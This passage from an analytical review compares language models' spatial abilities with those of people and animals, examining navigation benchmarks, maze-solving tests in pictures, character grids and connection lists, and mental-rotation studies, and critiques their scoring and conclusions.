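| Map sketching | 33.3 (96.6) | 33.3 (100.0) | 46.7 (66.7) |
| Route retracing | 6.6 | 23.6 | 27.5 |
| Shortcut discovery | 6.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 |

The navigation scores from first-person frames were very low. An SPL of 6.6 over 30 environments is about what a model would get from two perfect runs and 28 failures. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on retracing, at 7.4, but zero on shortcuts.

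GPT-4o's retracing score more than tripled when the model received map pictures instead of first-person frames. Ramakrishnan and colleagues designed the map pictures so that models wouldn't need to understand perspective. But the map version also removed turning and shortened the videos, so the improvement doesn't show that perspective was the main obstacle. Switching from map pictures to text made much less difference.

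People did worse with text on all three question tasks. Their map-sketching score dropped from 100% with map pictures to 66.7% with text, while GPT-4o's rose from 33.3% to 46.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.7% with text. The gap between people and models can therefore shrink because the format is harder for people. With only 30 map questions, a difference of a few points means little.

GPT-4o also scored about the same on shortcuts as on retracing in all three presentations, which is a little strange. If finding a shortcut requires a mental map and retracing requires only memory for a route, retracing should be easier. The model may have succeeded mostly in environments where it came across the goal quickly, in which case neither score measured the intended ability very well.

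The 2024 models were bad at the tasks in SPACE, but no animal took the same tests, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues had no direct comparison behind their conclusion that models fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals. The comparison is especially weak for the shortcut task, because in most repetitions of Tolman's experiment the animals didn't reliably take the shortcut.

### What the video leaves out

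A rat can use signals from its muscles and sense of balance for path integration, but the models had to infer all movement from changes between pictures. Their interfaces couldn't accept the longest first-person videos, so the researchers dropped every second frame. Neighbouring frames in the original videos are one action apart, so after the cut two successive pictures could be 60 degrees or half a metre apart, and a left turn followed by a right turn could disappear. Even with neighbouring frames, GPT-4o identified the movement between them only 59% of the time, so it was unlikely to work out a whole route correctly.

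The models also had no chance to explore before the test. Tolman's rats explored the table during training, and on the test they took an average of three and a half minutes to choose a path. Every rat went around the edge of the table and tried more than one other path before choosing. SPL would have penalised them heavily for this, because it counts every extra step as a detour.

These losses can't fully explain the models' low scores, because the people who answered SPACE's questions also watched a video without moving or exploring, and most of them did well. They had a lifetime of walking around to help them interpret the video, though.

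*Theory of Space* (2026) restores exploration by having models choose where to go in a text or visual world. They write out a map after each turn. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, often turned on the spot until it found a door and then went towards it. This could cover several rooms efficiently, but when the model saw a door early, it sometimes left without looking at the rest of the room. A model that explores for itself can therefore produce a worse map than one that is given a good walkthrough, and a low score might reflect poor exploration instead of poor memory.

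### Newer models

There appears to be no published rerun of SPACE on newer models, so it's unclear how much they have improved on its tasks. Other spatial tests suggest substantial but uneven progress. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 had the best average across eight benchmarks but still scored well below people. *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) reported scores of 61.0% for GPT-5.4 and 87.8% for people on a broad set of spatial tasks. These tests use different questions from SPACE, so the scores don't measure improvement since GPT-4o.

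Newer models seem much better at finding a route on a complete map. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) gave models text maps with obstacles and asked them to draw a path to the goal. GPT-5 drew a valid path every time at all three levels of difficulty, while GPT-4o's performance fell sharply as the maps became more complex. The paper didn't check whether the paths were the shortest possible, so the results can't be compared with SPL. But they suggest that if GPT-5 fails to navigate from video, it is more likely because it can't work out the map than because it can't plan a route.

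*Spatial4D-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5, planning a route from first-person video, turned right to enter a bedroom that was on the left. It explained the turn confidently, but the layout it described didn't match the video. This is a single case, though Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, that models were competent at basic perception but much weaker when they had to combine several views or follow changes over time.

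Better perception may still help. *SpatialTree* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts spatial abilities into four levels, from judging sizes and distances to acting in an environment, with cognitive maps at the second level. Training models on basic skills improved their performance at higher levels but could worsen other basic skills.

### Walking tours of real cities

*KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to SPACE's route tasks, and it uses real streets. It contains 1,000 questions about clips from 235 YouTube walking-tour videos, with each clip lasting up to ten minutes, or roughly a kilometre of walking. Each question has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%. To find the correct answers, the researchers matched the video frames to Google's street-level images, which gave them the camera's position and direction throughout each walk.

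The questions follow a common account of how people get to know a place, in which they first recognise landmarks, then learn the routes between them, and eventually form an overall map. One route question gives the camera's starting direction, and the model has to add up the turns to work out which way it faces at the end, which is a simple test of path integration. In other questions, the model has to decide whether the walker has returned to an earlier place, choose the set of directions that matches the walk, or work out the straight-line distance between the start and end.

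People watched the clips at 30 frames per second and answered 71.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 45% with 32 frames per clip, the most that some of the other models could handle, and 57% with as many frames as it could take. In a ten-minute clip, 32 frames are about 19 seconds apart, or around 30 metres of walking. A person could turn a corner, cross a street and turn again in that time.

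Mahendran and colleagues conclude that models don't do real path integration and instead rely on recognising places and reading signs. The evidence for this reliance is fairly good. When deciding whether a walker had returned to the same place, the models' written reasoning relied on matching frames, and two models beat people on this task. At choosing directions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.2% with video alone, 49.0% with video and a map with street names, and 37.4% when the map was unlabelled. It scored highest, 53.1%, with the labelled map and no video.

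The first half of the conclusion is harder to establish. With 19 seconds between frames, the video leaves out most of the movement that path integration would need, and the researchers acknowledge that the low frame rate may have contributed. GPT-5's 12-point improvement suggests that some of its original errors came from the missing frames. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, barely improved with 600 frames instead of 32, which suggests that it couldn't use the extra frames.

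To make up for the missing self-motion signals, the researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the camera's direction and coordinates. This hardly helped it choose the correct route on a map. The coordinates contain the information that path integration would produce, but the model still has to match them to the map.

### Giving the model a map

*World2Mind* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does more of this work for the model. Its software estimates depth from the video, identifies objects and builds a three-dimensional reconstruction. It then gives the model a text description of the layout from above, with the position, size and orientation of each object. For navigation questions, it can add a grid showing the open floor and where the camera went.

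The researchers tested three models on a small subset of VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of real places.

| Model | Average without map | Average with map | Route planning without map | Route planning with map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 54.0% | 34.7% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4% | 56.0% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 61.0% | 57.1% | 65.3% |

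All three models improved both on average and in route planning. The route-planning percentages are consistent with a set of only 49 questions, so GPT-5.2 gained about eight correct answers and Gemini 3 Pro gained four. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15 correct answers, which is harder to attribute to chance. Average scores also rose on MindCube, a benchmark that tests combining a few views of a scene.

The map sometimes lowered scores. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71.3% to 57.7% on estimating object size, and GPT-5.2 became less accurate at counting objects. Maps reconstructed from video contain errors, particularly where one object hides another, and a model that relies on the map may get an answer wrong that it could have got right from the pictures. Ruan and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the models to compare the map with the pictures and resolve any conflicts. Those instructions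 may account for part of the improvement, so the gains don't measure the effect of the map alone.

In another comparison, the researchers removed the video and left only the text description. On some tasks, including route planning, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost as well as they had with the video. This suggests that they could reason about a layout reasonably well once other software had worked it out. The scores in the table's "with map" columns therefore reflect both the model and the mapping software, whereas the rat in Tolman's experiment had to work out the layout and reason about it by itself.

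## Mazes as pictures, character grids and lists of connections

A rat in a maze sees only the walls around it and has to find out where the corridors lead. A model that receives a picture of the whole maze from above can plan its entire route before it moves. The task therefore tests planning on a diagram and requires little of the learning or memory that the water maze and the radial arm maze test.

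In SPACE's maze completion task, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues based on paper-and-pencil tests for people, the model sees the complete maze and chooses one move at a time. It has 250 moves to reach the goal, and the task doesn't penalize detours. Even so, in 2024 GPT-4o solved only 10.4% of the mazes from pictures and 21.5% from character grids, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 2.2% and 10.0%. There is no human score for this task.

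*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tests the opposite arrangement, in which the model has to explore without a map. On each turn, the model receives its own coordinates and the goal's, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and a record of everywhere it has been. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15 by 15 cells, and later solved a 30 by 30 maze but failed at 40 by 40. None of the other seven models solved a maze larger than 12 by 12.

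All the failures in the main test were loops, in which a model kept returning to the same cell until it reached the limit of ten visits. The limit was generous, since an explorer that backs out of each dead end once never needs more than about five visits to a cell. The models could also see a record of their earlier positions, so even this version doesn't test memory the way a real maze does. The language of the instructions also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 solved a 12 by 12 maze in English, but nothing larger than 8 by 8 when Einarsson gave it the same mazes in Icelandic.

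### One maze in three forms

A maze might have nine rooms in three rows of three, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. In a picture of it, lines mark the walls between rooms. A corridor runs along the top row to the right-hand corner, then down one room to a dead end, where a wall separates it from the goal below. The correct route takes six moves: right, down, left, down, right, right.

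In a character grid, a wall needs a character of its own, so the nine rooms become five rows of five characters:

```
S....
##.#.
...#.
.####
....G
```

A list of connections gives only the pairs of rooms that open onto each other. Here, the numbers are the column and row of each room, counting from 0 at the top left:

```
(1,0)-(1,1)   (0,2)-(1,2)   (0,0)-(1,0)   (2,0)-(2,1)
(1,1)-(0,1)   (1,2)-(2,2)   (1,0)-(2,0)   (0,1)-(0,2)
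start (0,0)   goal (2,2)
```

A solver given the picture first has to work out which marks are walls, where each room begins, and how many rows and columns there are. The character grid makes all of this explicit, but a language model receives the rows as one sequence, so in this maze each square comes six characters after the one above it, counting the line break.

The list leaves even less to work out. A solver can find the exits from the middle of the top row by looking for the three pairs that contain (1,0), without knowing that (1,0) is to the right of (0,0). If the coordinates were replaced with the names of nine railway stations, the puzzle would be just as easy for someone who didn't know where the stations were. A list therefore tests search through a network, with most of the spatial part already done.

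### Lists compared with character grids

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same mazes written as lists and as character grids, with 50 mazes of each size. The table shows the percentage of mazes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Maze size | List, with reasoning | List, without | Grid, with reasoning | Grid, without |
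| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 by 5 | 86 | 8 | 34 | 34 |
| 6 by 6 | 78 | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| 7 by 7 | 80 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 by 8 | 52 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| 9 by 9 | 42 | 2 | 14 | 10 |

The paper's abstract gives the results for the three smallest sizes as 80 to 86% with lists and 16 to 34% with grids, although the score with lists on 6 by 6 mazes was 78%. Reasoning step by step greatly improved scores with lists but barely changed them with grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat also did much better with lists when told to reason. GPT-5-mini didn't, scoring 30% with lists and 32% with grids on the smallest mazes.

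Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format and lack a robust internal model of space. The format clearly mattered for three of the four models, but all four had oddly similar scores on the grids. With step-by-step reasoning, they scored between 26% and 34% on the smallest grids and between 10% and 14% on the largest. On the smallest mazes presented as lists, they ranged from 30% to 86%. Since the models differed so much on the lists, something in the grid test may be lowering all their scores.

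The scoring may have caused some of the failures. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the stored path, although the mazes contained loops and could have more than one good route. Turning rooms into characters can also change the coordinates. In the small maze above, the goal is at (2,2) in the list but at (4,4) in the character grid, so a model could trace the right route and still give the wrong numbers. It isn't clear whether this happened. Checking each answer against the walls instead of a stored path would show how many of the rejected routes were valid.

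GPT-5-mini's results give another reason to doubt the scores. In a separate test using lists, the model was asked which of two places was nearer along the corridors, and it answered all four questions correctly for every 5 by 5 maze. It's hard to see how it could do that without finding the routes, yet it got credit for only 30% of routes in mazes of the same size and format. The real gap between formats could be quite different from the reported one.

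### MazeBench and the effect of reasoning effort

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduces *MazeBench*, a set of 110 computer-generated mazes shown as pictures in the style of an old video game. The core set has 100 mazes, and the other ten are very hard ones of 20 by 20 squares. The model must state whether a route exists and, if so, give the length of the shortest route and its moves. All of this must be correct, and the moves must match one of the stored shortest routes. In 31 of the mazes there is no route, and the correct answer is to say so.

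Rodríguez Salgado ran most of the tests in March 2026 and added newer models in April. Several of these models have a setting that limits how much reasoning text they can generate before answering. The table shows how many of the 100 core mazes they solved at each setting.

| Model | None | Low | Medium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
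| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | not tested |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes but only seven of the other 92. Rodríguez Salgado takes this as evidence that the model reads the pictures correctly but fails at planning. That doesn't quite follow, because a nearly empty maze has hardly any walls to misread. Reasoning raised the total solved from 15 to 92, which shows that GPT-5.5 needs intermediate steps, but it might use those steps to work out the picture as well as to plan.

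GPT-5.5 solved four of the ten hardest mazes with medium effort. Three of those four had no route, so it found a correct route in only one of the seven mazes that had one. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to a search that outgrows the space available for reasoning. Two of the six failures did hit the output limit. In another, the model wrongly decided that no route existed, and in the other three it gave the right length but a route that didn't match.

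It is odd to get a route's length right but the route itself wrong, and the scoring may be partly responsible. The benchmark stores at most 50 shortest routes per maze. A trip of eight squares across and four down has 495 equally short routes on open floor, so a correct answer can easily be missing from the stored set. Walls reduce the number, but perhaps not always to below 50. This could also explain some of GPT-5.5's four misses on the core mazes. None of the four mazes came from the hardest core group, and two came from a group that includes mazes with few or no walls.

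### How much of the difficulty is reading the picture

Rodríguez Salgado also gave two Claude models the correct character grid instead of the picture. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes from pictures and 90 from grids. The paper reports a rise from 6 to 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this compares pictures without reasoning to grids with low effort. With low effort for both, the rise is from 2 to 80. These models could evidently solve most of the mazes once they knew where the walls were.

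Some of their mistakes with pictures followed a pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 read a 5 by 5 maze as 7 by 7, an 8 by 8 as 10 by 10, and a 9 by 9 as 11 by 11. It counted two extra rows and two extra columns each time, as if it were including the edges of the picture in the maze.

If counting is the problem, labels should help. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, drew grid lines and coordinates onto pictures of mazes. With these labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the hardest of three levels rose from 24% to 82%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus rose from 0% to 98%. GPT-5.4 solved 74% without the labels and 72% with them, so it probably had little trouble counting.

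By November 2026, the strongest models could solve ordinary mazes about as well from pictures as from text. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked models for a complete route in one reply. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved 89.3% of mazes from pictures and 82.2% from character grids, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 97.8% and 98.7%. When the models could make up to three moves at a time and then see the maze again, both solved at least 96% in either format. These scores aren't directly comparable with *MazeBench*'s, because *Lost in the Grid* accepted any route to the exit up to three times as long as the shortest one.

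GPT-6.1 still often misread mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines, giving the correct row and column of a marked square only 43.3% of the time. Adding labels along the edges raised this to 88.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reading pictures more accurately would by itself improve planning. They trained only the image-processing part of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, using questions about what was in each square of a different grid game. None of the training involved mazes. The model's success rate on maze pictures rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. Since the part that does the reasoning hadn't changed, misreading the pictures must have caused most of the earlier failures.

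Models can still do very badly when they have to figure out what the objects in a maze do. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B whole mazes from above, some with keys, doors, switches and gates that the prompt didn't explain. The models solved six of 150 runs in total and none of the 105 with a switch and a gate, even though in 38 of those 105 the model stood on a working switch and needed only to use it.

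This is closer to the situation of an animal that has to discover how an apparatus works, but the very low scores seem to reflect trouble with pictures at least as much as trouble with switches. In preliminary tests on other mazes, explaining the objects didn't help. The models solved 25 of 45 runs with an explanation and 27 without. Removing the text description of the current state cut the number from 27 to five. Guruprasad and colleagues deliberately left that description out of the main test, so the models had to notice the effect of each action by comparing pictures.

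### Searching a maze in words

In one *MazeBench* transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the picture into text row by row, marking each square as wall or open. It then tried a route, ran into a wall, backed up, tried others, and settled on the shortest one it had found. This method was closer to trial and error and doesn't guarantee the shortest route, although Rodríguez Salgado describes it as breadth-first search in prose. A true breadth-first search would always find the shortest route because it checks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

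Rodríguez Salgado infers that even the high-scoring models brute-force the answer rather than plan spatially as humans do. The models solved more mazes when they could write more, and some ran out of space on the largest ones. Telling them not to use a grid didn't change their method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still started mapping the rows, and GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes, compared with 19 with the normal prompt.

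This is good evidence that the models work through a maze one step at a time, but "brute force" seems too strong a term for GPT-5.5. At low effort it used an average of about 1,000 tokens per maze. That would easily be enough to copy out the 81 squares of a 9 by 9 maze and then do an orderly search that visits each open square once. Trying every possible route would usually take far more tokens.

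It's also unclear whether step-by-step search differs from what people do. Rodríguez Salgado writes that a person traces a 20 by 20 maze in seconds, but tested no people and lists human timings as future work. In an easy maze, the route may well be obvious at a glance. In a hard one, people follow a corridor, hit a dead end and go back, which is also a serial search. An impression of the general layout isn't enough, because a single gap in a wall can decide whether a route exists.

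The best way to find out would be to time people and count models' tokens on the same mazes, keeping the correct route the same length while making the dead ends longer. If people's times and models' token counts rise together as the dead ends grow, both are probably searching in a similar way. If people's times stay the same, Rodríguez Salgado is right that people are doing something else.

Another useful test would be to move one wall after the model has solved the maze and ask for a new route. A model that has kept a usable map should need much less work the second time. Li and colleagues tried something similar by asking the same distance question twice, with two other questions in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its entire search and was right 98% of the time on the smallest mazes. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refer back to its earlier answer and was right 50% of the time both times,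 no better than guessing. Li and colleagues treat repeating the work as a sign that a model isn't building up spatial knowledge, but here the more accurate model was the one that repeated it.

If the score is meant to show only whether a model can solve mazes of this kind, any correct route counts, and searching a grid is a reasonable way to plan one. The strategy matters more for predicting where the model will fail. Copying a maze into rows and columns works only if the maze has them, and a hand-drawn maze with winding corridors doesn't. A person with a pencil would probably solve it about as well as one on a square grid. *MazeBench* contains only square grids, so its scores can't show whether a model could do the same.

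### Answers drawn as pictures or video

Some models can answer by drawing the route, which is closer to what a person does with a pencil, but so far this has mostly made the task harder. Zhu and colleagues gave Google's image model Nano Banana 2 20 easy mazes. It solved 15% when it drew its answer and 35% when it reasoned in text. It solved 55% when it first drew grid lines and coordinates onto the maze and then answered in text, and 85% when the researchers supplied a correctly drawn grid.

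Zhao, Song and Wang (2026) also found in *GenPuzzle* that image models did especially badly on mazes. A model has to return the same maze with a valid path added, so it can fail by altering a wall or by choosing the wrong route. A low score for a drawn answer is therefore weak evidence that the model plans badly.

A model can also alternate between choosing a move and drawing the resulting maze. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Uni-MMMU* that GPT-4.1 solved 18.1% of 6 by 6 mazes when it worked with an image generator in this way, and 9.4% on its own. But almost none of the generated pictures were correct, and the share of correct individual moves fell from 56.1% to 49.0%.

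Zhu and colleagues found a likely explanation for gains like this. They used a procedure from earlier studies, including *Uni-MMMU*, in which the program ran for exactly as many rounds as the shortest solution required, and this revealed the length of the answer. Models kept much of their score even when random noise replaced the pictures. When stopping was left to the models, most of the small gains on mazes disappeared. The image generator may therefore have contributed little to GPT-4.1's improvement.

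Video models receive a picture of the maze and generate a clip of something moving through it, instead of writing out a search. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes mazes among its 27 tasks for such models and multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules along the way. Otherwise, a clip in which a marker slid through a wall to the exit could count as a success, and one in which nothing moved would get credit for breaking no rules. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100 across all the tasks.

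Video models usually start with random noise and refine the frames over many steps. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) examined two such models on more than 480 mazes and found that the models commit to a route early in this process. A model can therefore choose a route through a maze without writing out a grid and trying one path after another in words.

In *ViDecide* (2026), video models exceeded 98% on mazes after training, whichever method they used to generate the video, and the researchers left mazes out of their main comparison. However, He and colleagues found that training on artificial tasks helped with realistic ones only as far as it covered the skills those realistic tasks required. The 98% may mostly reflect practice on similar mazes, and it would be worth testing the same models on differently shaped ones.

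## Mental rotation in three-dimensional images and in number grids

A maze score shows whether the solver found a route, but researchers have to infer the method from transcripts and token counts. Psychologists timed answers to study the method more directly in mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turned to a new angle.

### Shepard and Metzler's experiment

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object twice, usually from different angles, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image. The angle between the two ranged from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

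The mirror images are an important control because an object and its mirror image have the same parts with the same measurements, like a left and a right shoe, so nobody can tell them apart by counting cubes.

When the objects matched, the average response time rose almost linearly with the angle between them, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four seconds at 180. The increase was about as steep for objects rotated in depth as for drawings rotated within the page. Shepard and Metzler concluded that people imagine one object turning until it lines up with the other.

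Accuracy couldn't have supported this conclusion. Participants got only about 3% of the pairs wrong, so accuracy could vary little with the angle. More errors at large angles would have shown that those pairs were harder, but not why. A steady increase in response time with each extra degree is what one would expect if people were turning something in their minds.

In *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain*, a later brain-imaging study of 40 people, average response times were 1.32 seconds at 45 degrees, 1.52 at 90, 1.76 at 135 and 1.82 at 180. The last 45 degrees added only 0.06 seconds, which doesn't fit a constant speed of rotation. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) also questions the constant speed and proposes a neural network that turns objects in separate steps. The network could explain why times rise with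 the angle, but not why people take longer at 180 degrees than at 120, since it usually needs only one step for either. Response times are therefore good evidence that the angle matters, but weaker evidence about how people rotate the image.

### The paper test

In 1978, Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse made the drawings into a paper test that a whole class could take at once. Each of its 20 items shows one figure and four possible matches. Two of the four show the same object at another angle, and the other two show mirror images or different objects. The test-taker has to find both matches. Someone choosing two at random would do so on one item in six.

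A paper test can't time each answer, so it lacks the measurement that made the 1971 experiment informative. A time limit still favors people who rotate quickly, but it also favors people who use any other fast and accurate method. In a 2018 analysis of what the test measures, the psychologist Mary Hegarty found that people use other strategies as well as mental images. Someone with a high score is good at these problems and probably, but not certainly, good at mental rotation.

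### Pigeons, baboons and a sea lion

Researchers have studied mental rotation in several animals, so it is an exception to the remark by Ramakrishnan and colleagues that research on small-scale abilities is specific to humans.

According to *Recognition of rotated objects and cognitive offloading in dogs*, pigeons can tell mirror-image shapes apart equally quickly and accurately at any angle. Experimenters found no effect of angle even when they used unfamiliar shapes, rotated the sample and delayed the choices. Lion-tailed macaques recognised unrotated shapes faster than rotated ones, but their response times had no clear relationship with the angle.

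Other animals have produced results more like those of people. In 1993, Jacques Vauclair and colleagues reported that baboons' response times rose with the angle of rotation, but only when the sample appeared on the right side of the animal's view. In 1997, Björn Mauck and Guido Dehnhardt reported a similar rise in a California sea lion, although they tested only one animal.

The pigeons solve the problem very well, apparently without mental rotation, so accuracy alone isn't enough to show that rotation took place. *Effect of Attentional Bias on the 3D Rotated Objects Recognition Ability*, another study of dogs, describes two other ways to recognise a rotated object: remembering several views of it, or using features that stay the same from every view.

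People don't always use mental rotation either. According to the review of the pigeon experiments, human response times showed no rotation effect when the wrong answers were arbitrary shapes instead of mirror images. A test that uses arbitrary shapes as wrong answers may therefore not require mental rotation.

### What SPACE changed

SPACE adapts the Vandenberg and Kuse test for models, using Shepard and Metzler's shapes. Each item has one correct choice instead of two, which raises the chance level from one in six to one in four. The objects can turn around several axes.

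The wrong choices also changed. Vandenberg and Kuse used mirror images as well as other figures, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe SPACE's three wrong choices as rotated versions of "an alternate shape". If that shape isn't a mirror image, a solver might reject it by comparing arm lengths. If all three wrong choices show the same shape, the correct answer is the odd one out, so a solver could find it without looking at the reference object.

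The text version replaces the solid objects with flat grids of digits or words. It resembles an older paper test in which people decide whether a flat shape has been turned or flipped over. Turning a 3 by 3 grid clockwise by 90 degrees looks like this:

```
A B C        G D A
D E F   ->   H E B
G H I        I F C
```

In a clockwise quarter turn of the three-by-three grid, the entry in row r and column c moves to row c and column 4 − r. B starts in row 1, column 2, so it moves to row 2, column 3. A solver can apply this rule to each of the nine entries without imagining the grid turning. A half turn is easier, because reading the original grid backwards gives the answer. This method gives no reason to expect larger angles to take longer.

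In the published examples, the wrong grids are mirror images of the reference, so the text version keeps the original control. But a solver may not need the full rule, because a flip, unlike a turn, reverses the order of the corners. In one example, the corners of a grid of words, read clockwise from the top left, are "view", "back", "none" and "view". Of the four choices, only the correct one has "none" straight after "back" when read the same way.

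SPACE's image and text versions therefore test quite different things. In the image version, a solver must work out a solid shape from a flat picture, including parts that may be hidden, and then compare it with a shape rotated in depth. The text version gives the position of every entry in the grid, and the solver only has to rotate the grid within its plane.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored highest of the models on both versions, with 33.3% from images and 41.9% from text. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 32.3% and 41.2%. People scored 78.5% and 90.0% without being allowed pen and paper. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the text version is substantially easier, so the higher text scores don't show that models reason better in words than in pictures.

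The low text scores are still striking, because a few lines of code could solve every item. The image scores are harder to interpret, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked whether models could read the pictures in several other tasks but didn't do so for the cube figures. A model may have failed because it misread the figures.

### Flat and solid shapes since 2025

By August 2025, the best models had little trouble with flat rotation in pictures. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* reports results on SpatialViz, a benchmark with separate tasks for flat and solid shapes. GPT-5 scored 91.3% on flat rotation, slightly above the 90.0% for people. On solid shapes it scored 30.0%, compared with 79.2% for people and a listed chance level of 25%.

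With a different prompt, GPT-5's score on solid shapes fell below chance, which the paper calls alarming. The scores are consistent with a set of 80 questions. On a set that size, GPT-5 would have answered 15 correctly and guessing would average 20, a difference that bad luck could easily explain.

On STARE, another benchmark in the same evaluation, GPT-5 also did better on transformations of flat shapes (56.7%) than of solid ones (38.2%), while people scored at least 95% on both. GPT-5's near-perfect score on SpatialViz's flat task didn't carry over to every task with flat shapes.

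*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) examines SpatialViz's solid rotation task more closely. The model sees a stack of cubes and must pick which of three other stacks is not a rotation of it. GPT-5.2 got 50.0% right, Gemini 3.5 Pro 40.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 37.5%. Guessing would score about 33%, so only GPT-5.2 clearly beat chance.

Some of the rise from 30% for GPT-5 to 50% for GPT-5.2 may come from differences in the questions rather than progress between the models. Hayashi and Hirata used 40 problems, apparently half as many as the earlier evaluation, and the two evaluations list different numbers of choices. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

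Hayashi and Hirata then gave GPT-5.2 a tool that stored each stack as a three-dimensional model. GPT-5.2 could send a command such as "left:30" and receive a picture of the rotated stack, so it no longer had to perform the rotation itself.

| What GPT-5.2 could do | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Look only at the original pictures | 50% |
| Turn the stacks step by step | 50–62.5% |
| View the stacks through a full circle | 52.5% |
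| Reset all the stacks to the same standard view | 85–97.5% |

The tool helped only a little until it also lined up the stacks. After a reset, matching stacks looked identical, so the model only had to compare pictures. The 97.5% result therefore shows that GPT-5.2 could tell the stacks apart once the tool had done the rotation.

In the step-by-step version, the model mostly used the tool to inspect the stacks and describe their parts in words. Hayashi and Hirata never saw it turn a stack until it matched another and then confirm the match. When they asked it directly to line up pairs of views, it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. VGGT, a vision model trained to work out camera positions, found the correct rotation in 41 of the 80. VGGT is also a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, so Hayashi and Hirata reasonably suspect that the language model's difficulty comes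 from its training rather than its basic design.

They also tested whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a turn of 15 degrees. It named the direction correctly in one of six cases, when the object had turned right. But it also answered "right" for turns to the left, upwards and clockwise, so the correct answer may have been luck. Six cases are too few to measure the ability precisely, but they suggest one reason the tool didn't help much, since a model that can't tell which way an object has turned can't choose the next turn sensibly.

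*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "mental rotation" for a different task. The model sees two views of a pile of objects, 90 or 180 degrees apart, and counts the objects visible in one view but not in the other. People got 46.4% right at 90 degrees and 45.8% at 180. Rim and colleagues acknowledge that such low human scores leave less room to tell models apart.

The task may also be a poor test of mental rotation. Doubling the angle made almost no difference to people's accuracy, and the solver can already see both views. The task may be hard mostly because the solver has to match identical-looking objects between the pictures and count them.

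### What could replace response time

Clock time wouldn't work as a measure for a model, because it depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the model. Measuring computation isn't much better if the model answers immediately, because a standard language model does roughly the same amount for each token. A one-word answer about a pair of pictures of the same size therefore takes about as much computation for a rotation of 20 degrees as for one of 180.

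A model that reasons in text can generate more tokens on harder problems, so token count is the most obvious substitute for response time. *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025) compared the two on puzzles from school spatial-ability tests. Three people answered 402 questions, and the researchers used features of each puzzle to predict how long people took and how much text models produced. Puzzles that needed more reasoning took people longer and generally led models to write more. Models also wrote more when the pictures had more parts.

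This is encouraging, but the angle of rotation wasn't one of the features. The study also found almost no correlation (0.021) between the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and their accuracy, and presents this as a difference from people. That isn't evidence against using token counts as a substitute for response time, because Shepard and Metzler's participants were nearly always right and their times still rose with the angle.

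Token limits are also a practical problem. *Holistic Evaluation* found that a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off more than half of GPT-5's answers on SpatialViz. Even with a limit of 16,384, Grok-4 ran out of tokens on more than 300 of the 1,180 questions. If larger angles require more tokens, a limit would remove the answers that matter most.

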